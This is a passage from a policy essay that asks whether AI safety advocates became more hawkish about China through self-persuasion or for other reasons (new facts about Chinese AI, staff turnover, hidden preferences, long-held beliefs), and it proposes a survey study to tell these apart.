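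Stefan Elbe, in *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), warned that treating AIDS as a security threat could change priorities. Governments might hand the response to military and intelligence agencies, put soldiers and elites first in line for treatment, and treat people with HIV as a danger to others. Some money went to foreign armies' health programmes, but PEPFAR spent most of its money on treating and preventing the disease among civilians. The most contested distortion came from a different ally, religious conservatives, who favoured Congress's requirement that a third of the prevention money go to programmes promoting abstinence until marriage. AI safety advocates who rely on defence hawks might similarly see their allies' priorities shape what Congress passes, even if the advocates' own beliefs never change.

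No published study appears to have measured AIDS campaigners' beliefs before and after they adopted the security argument. Some scholars moved away from it in print. Alex de Waal warned in 2003 that the epidemic could undermine African states' ability to govern. In 2006 he published *AIDS and Power*, which tried to explain why no such political crisis had occurred. The same year he and two colleagues, including the AIDS researcher Alan Whiteside, reviewed the claims about African armies and found much of the evidence thin. But scholars gain professionally from correcting an earlier claim, while a campaigner who does so may lose funding for the cause.

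### Cases chosen by their endings

Historians write about imperial Germany and the origins of the Cold War because the consequences were enormous, so it is hard to tell from their work how common entrapment is. Suppose that leaders made strong security arguments in fifty campaigns and were trapped in five. If historians wrote books about those five and only one of the others, readers would think entrapment was the usual result. Snyder himself says that some great powers pulled back in time. Britain made peace with France and Russia at the start of the twentieth century to concentrate on Germany, and the United States adopted a more patient strategy after Vietnam.

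Private papers are also an indirect record of belief. Nitze wrote his February 1950 study partly to persuade colleagues whose support he needed. He made his 1953 admissions at a seminar with Acheson after both had left office, when they may have enjoyed recalling how skillfully they had managed everyone. Truman's remarks about Korea survive partly because an aide wrote them down. Nobody asked any of these men the same question in 1946 and again in 1950. Historians may not have even this kind of private record for AI safety advocates, whose frankest conversations probably take place in messaging apps that delete them.

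## Other explanations for more hawkish views

An advocate who sounds more hawkish in 2026 than she did in 2022 may have been persuaded by her own arguments, but she could also be responding to news about Chinese AI, or telling officials what they want to hear. She may have held these views all along and only recently had reason to express them. If her organisation sounds more hawkish, it may just have hired different people.

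### How close Chinese AI has come

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is the most obvious news that could have changed advocates' minds. R1 briefly matched the best American system that February, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index (reported in Business Today, 2026). Stanford concluded that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". The two countries' models had traded the lead several times, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead.

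Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A 2.7% lead could amount to several months if scores are rising slowly, but that wouldn't explain why Stanford found that the lead changed hands and Epoch found that it never did. The two evidently measured different things. Epoch also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

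The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking and warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI and its American counterpart later tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

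The gap between American and Chinese AI models may have been growing again by late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives estimates of up to nine months. These estimates came after Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers made their models harder to copy.

An advocate who became more worried in early 2025 that China could catch up (claim 1) therefore had good reason. But if she was responding to the facts, she should have become a little less worried when the gap widened. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian of GovAI, gives some reason to doubt that people in Washington react this way. Qian says several people there told her that the United States should first get further ahead, so that it would be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how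 far ahead was far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks the worry is more about psychology than capability. She doesn't identify the people she spoke to, so they may not have been AI safety advocates.

### What Beijing seems to want

The size of the gap matters more if the Chinese government is trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Its published plans suggest it has other priorities. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 includes only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence".

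Observers who have looked at other evidence mostly agree. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that China's leaders responded to R1 by pushing for economic growth, wider use of AI and self-sufficiency in the technology behind it. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on uses of AI they can monitor and steer. New guidelines in October 2026 again called for wider use, along with systems for monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*.

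Official plans can be misleading, and a government could keep an AGI programme secret. But a large programme would need a great deal of centrally controlled computing power, and Transformer finds no concerted move in that direction. Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the official plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

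China's restraint may also be partly involuntary. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. If a chip shortage is keeping them from racing to AGI, they might start once they have enough chips. That would be a reason to accept claim 2, that denying China chips lowers risk.

Some of what Washington heard about Chinese intentions was probably false. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. An advocate who believed claims like that one could become more hawkish by reasoning sensibly from them, without self-persuasion.

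New evidence also bears on claim 5, that no agreement with Beijing is worth pursuing. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Four days later Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slowing down, and China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. Still, advocates who accepted claim 5 because Chinese leaders seemed not to care about catastrophic risk should now be less sure of it.

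### Concern or racing

These facts justify concern about Chinese AI, but they do not by themselves justify claim 4, that the United States should speed up. To accept that claim, an advocate also has to believe that coming second would be disastrous and that speeding up would prevent it.

Shorter forecasts for advanced AI make the first belief easier to hold. A six-month lead today might decide who builds AGI first if AGI is two years away, but it hardly matters if AGI is twenty years away, because the lead could disappear and return several times. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. But a shorter forecast also leaves less time to make AI safe. In September 2026, Amodei cited faster progress as a reason to slow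 down.

Whether speeding up would help depends on how Chinese companies keep up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that America has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, which on its own should leave Chinese models about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about six and a half months, and 80,000 Hours attributes much of the difference to distillation from American models. Chinese companies also buy, smuggle or rent American chips. If this is right, Washington could protect its lead by cutting off distillation and access to chips, while faster American progress would partly give Chinese companies better models to copy. 80,000 Hours openly favours slowing down if safety requires it, so it has a reason to like this conclusion, but its estimates are close to ChinaTalk's.

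Some people outside Washington argued about the same news on LessWrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accused the site's members of underestimating Chinese AI and refusing to change their minds after DeepSeek. One commenter accepted the first charge but said this did not mean that a Western slowdown would be useless because China would not join. Another described China as "fast following" and thought DeepSeek had strengthened the case for slowing down. The few people who chose to answer a combative post may not be typical, but they show that someone could learn about R1, become more worried about China and still reject racing. If Washington advocates moved to claim 4 after the same news, something else probably contributed.

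### Turnover

A movement can become more hawkish without any of its members changing their minds. Suppose 20 of 100 advocates are hawkish, and 100 newcomers join, 60 of them hawkish. The movement now has 80 hawks among 200 people, so the hawkish share has risen from 20% to 40%.

If 10 of the original advocates also convert, 90 of the 200 advocates are hawks, or 45%. Conversion accounts for only 5 points of the 25-point rise. This looks small because the original group now makes up only half of the movement. But a tenth of that group has changed its mind, which would matter a lot to anyone studying how the work changes people.

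Departures can have the same effect as arrivals. If nobody joins and 50 of the 80 non-hawkish advocates leave, 20 of the remaining 50 are hawkish, which is again 40%. Turnover can also hide conversion. If 10 of the original advocates convert but only 10 of the 100 newcomers are hawkish, a survey of the whole movement would still show 20%.

There has been plenty of money to bring in newcomers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This produced a pool of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Besides CSET and the Horizon Fellowship, Open Philanthropy funded the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that has advised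 the Pentagon since the 1940s. Matheny, CSET's first director, became RAND's chief executive in 2022. According to Transformer, Amodei credited a RAND draft with the strategy for democracies in his 2024 essay.

Working alongside defence analysts could make someone more hawkish, but organisations like these also attract people who already think that way. Funding totals cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could use old versions of organisations' websites to see who joined and left each year, but they would still need to know what people believed when they arrived. Horizon and RAND could help by asking new fellows and staff for their views on the five claims before they start.

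The competition argument can cause turnover by attracting people who want to beat China, as in Snyder's theory of blowback. But the movement has recently been recruiting very different newcomers. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an eight-week fellowship for about a dozen social media creators, who had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as automation or the risk of catastrophe. If researchers count such creators as advocates, the movement's average view could become less hawkish even while the views of its Washington staff stay the same or become more hawkish.

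### The cost of seeming soft on China

Advocates who favour cooperation with China can be attacked for saying so. After Senator Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", as Transformer reports. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. A young analyst who hopes to work for a defence committee is more vulnerable to such attacks than a well-known senator, and may decide not to risk them.

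If advocates are hiding their views, their public and private answers should differ. For example, 60 of 100 might say in public that America must speed up, while only 30 agree in a confidential survey. Under self-persuasion, that gap should shrink over time as advocates come to believe what they have been saying.

Hidden views can also surface suddenly. The economist Timur Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe fell so quickly in 1989. Many people had privately opposed them but would not say so until enough others did. If Washington advocates have hidden their doubts about racing in the same way, a few respected colleagues who speak up might prompt many others to do so within months.

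Advocates may also feel pressure in the opposite direction. In the LessWrong argument, one commenter guessed that opponents of an AI race had been slow to point out DeepSeek's progress because doing so would encourage a race. An advocate who has come to think America should race might keep quiet about it among friends who consider racing reckless. So what she tells other AI safety people in private may not be her real opinion either.

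Groups in the movement change their message when a new audience becomes available. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, as public discontent with AI companies grew, some groups began paying for videos that warn a mass audience about human extinction. This looks more like strategic framing than belief drift, since these groups returned to the movement's original worry once there was an audience for it. But the groups behind the videos, such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, are mostly different from those that built their case on competition with China.

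### Beliefs that never changed

Some advocates may always have feared authoritarian control of AI. Concern about lasting dictatorship is older than the competition argument. In a 2008 chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could help a totalitarian government stay in power indefinitely. Someone who read this as a student could have arrived in Washington already convinced that the Chinese government must not lead in AI. CSET's first statements in 2019 and Scott Alexander's remarks in 2022 are consistent with this belief.

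An advocate's belief could become more visible without becoming stronger. Few reporters or officials asked AI safety researchers about China in 2018, but many did after R1. Her published work would therefore contain much more about China after R1 than in 2018, although she might have given the same answer in 2018 if asked.

An advocate who sincerely fears authoritarian control should worry about it outside China too. Caplan was especially worried about a single world government, because it would have no rivals to compete with it or shelter refugees. The advocate should also object to selling advanced chips to other dictatorships, and worry about an American president using AI to keep himself in power. If she raises the danger only when the subject is China, she is more likely to be responding to her audience.

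A claim to have always believed something is hard to verify, because almost anyone can make it and may misremember their earlier views. Laboratory experiments also suggest that people who already hold a view become more convinced of it by arguing for it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations, which the table sets beside those of self-persuasion.

| Explanation | When views change | Private views | Newcomers | If the incentive goes |
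|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | After someone starts making the argument | Move towards her public statements | Become more hawkish in the job | Hawkish beliefs last, at least for a while |
| New facts | After important news, in either direction | Match her public statements | Respond to news much as veterans do | No change |
| Turnover | The average changes as people join and leave; individuals do not | Stay the same for each person | Arrive more hawkish than existing staff | No change until hiring changes |
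| Preference falsification | Public statements change with the political climate | Less hawkish than her public statements | Quickly learn what not to say | Public statements soften, perhaps suddenly |
| Long-held belief | They do not | Hawkish from the start | No clear prediction | No change |

Timing is the least useful column in the table for early 2025, because DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office. Advocates received alarming news about China just as the competition argument became more useful to them and a new administration began hiring. Almost any explanation in the table could fit an advocate who became more hawkish that spring.

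Several explanations can be true of the same person. An advocate might have been mildly afraid of Chinese dominance when she joined a think tank, become more worried after DeepSeek released R1, and then exaggerated her worry to please a senator. A study should therefore estimate how much each explanation contributes rather than try to pick one.

### A study that could separate them

Researchers could recruit about 100 advocates who work on federal policy and 100 people outside Washington with similar concerns, such as technical safety researchers in California or policy staff in London. They would match the second group to the first on initial views of the five claims. Every six months, both groups would rate their confidence in each claim from 0 to 100%. They would also estimate how hard AI will be to align and how bad it would be if China led, since a change in either belief could lead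 someone to accept claim 4.

Suppose average confidence in claim 4 rises from 20% to 35% in Washington and from 20% to 30% elsewhere. News that reached everyone could explain 10 of the 15 points, and something about Washington could explain the other five. To find out whether those five points came from making the competition argument or from being around people in Washington, the researchers would ask advocates how often they made the argument. They would then compare those who made it every week with colleagues in the same buildings who worked on other issues, such as biosecurity. This comparison would be imperfect, because people who already like the argument may choose to make it more often.

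Many current advocates have been making the national-security argument for years, so the most useful people to study would be those who have not yet started making it. Researchers could survey all the finalists for a fellowship such as Horizon's before anyone learned the result, then follow both those who got a place and those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be fairly similar at first, apart from whatever the selectors preferred. Longtime advocates could share old emails or job applications as dated evidence of their earlier views.

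The researchers would also collect participants' public statements and have people who had not seen the survey answers rate those statements on the same five claims. They would need to keep following advocates who left Washington. If an advocate's public statements softened after she left but her confidential answers had never been hawkish, she had probably been hiding her views. If her statements and answers both stayed hawkish, she probably believed what she said.

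Advocates would have to trust that their answers would not leak. A university could store names separately from answers and publish only group averages. Ideally, Coefficient Giving would not pay for the study, because many participants depend on its grants and might give the answers they thought it wanted. A more anonymous technique is to give half the participants four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus claim 4, and ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share who accept claim 4. But even with 100 people in each half, the margin of error would be nearly 30 percentage points, so asking directly, in confidence, would be more informative.

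The study could detect only fairly large changes. If individual answers typically move about 20 points between surveys for many reasons, 100 people per group would give a good chance of detecting an extra eight-point change in Washington. Detecting a four-point change, roughly how far debaters' factual beliefs moved after 15 minutes of preparation, would take about 400 people per group, and there are probably fewer advocates than that. Repeating the survey for several years would average out some of the noise, and the effect would also become easier to detect if it grows with practice.
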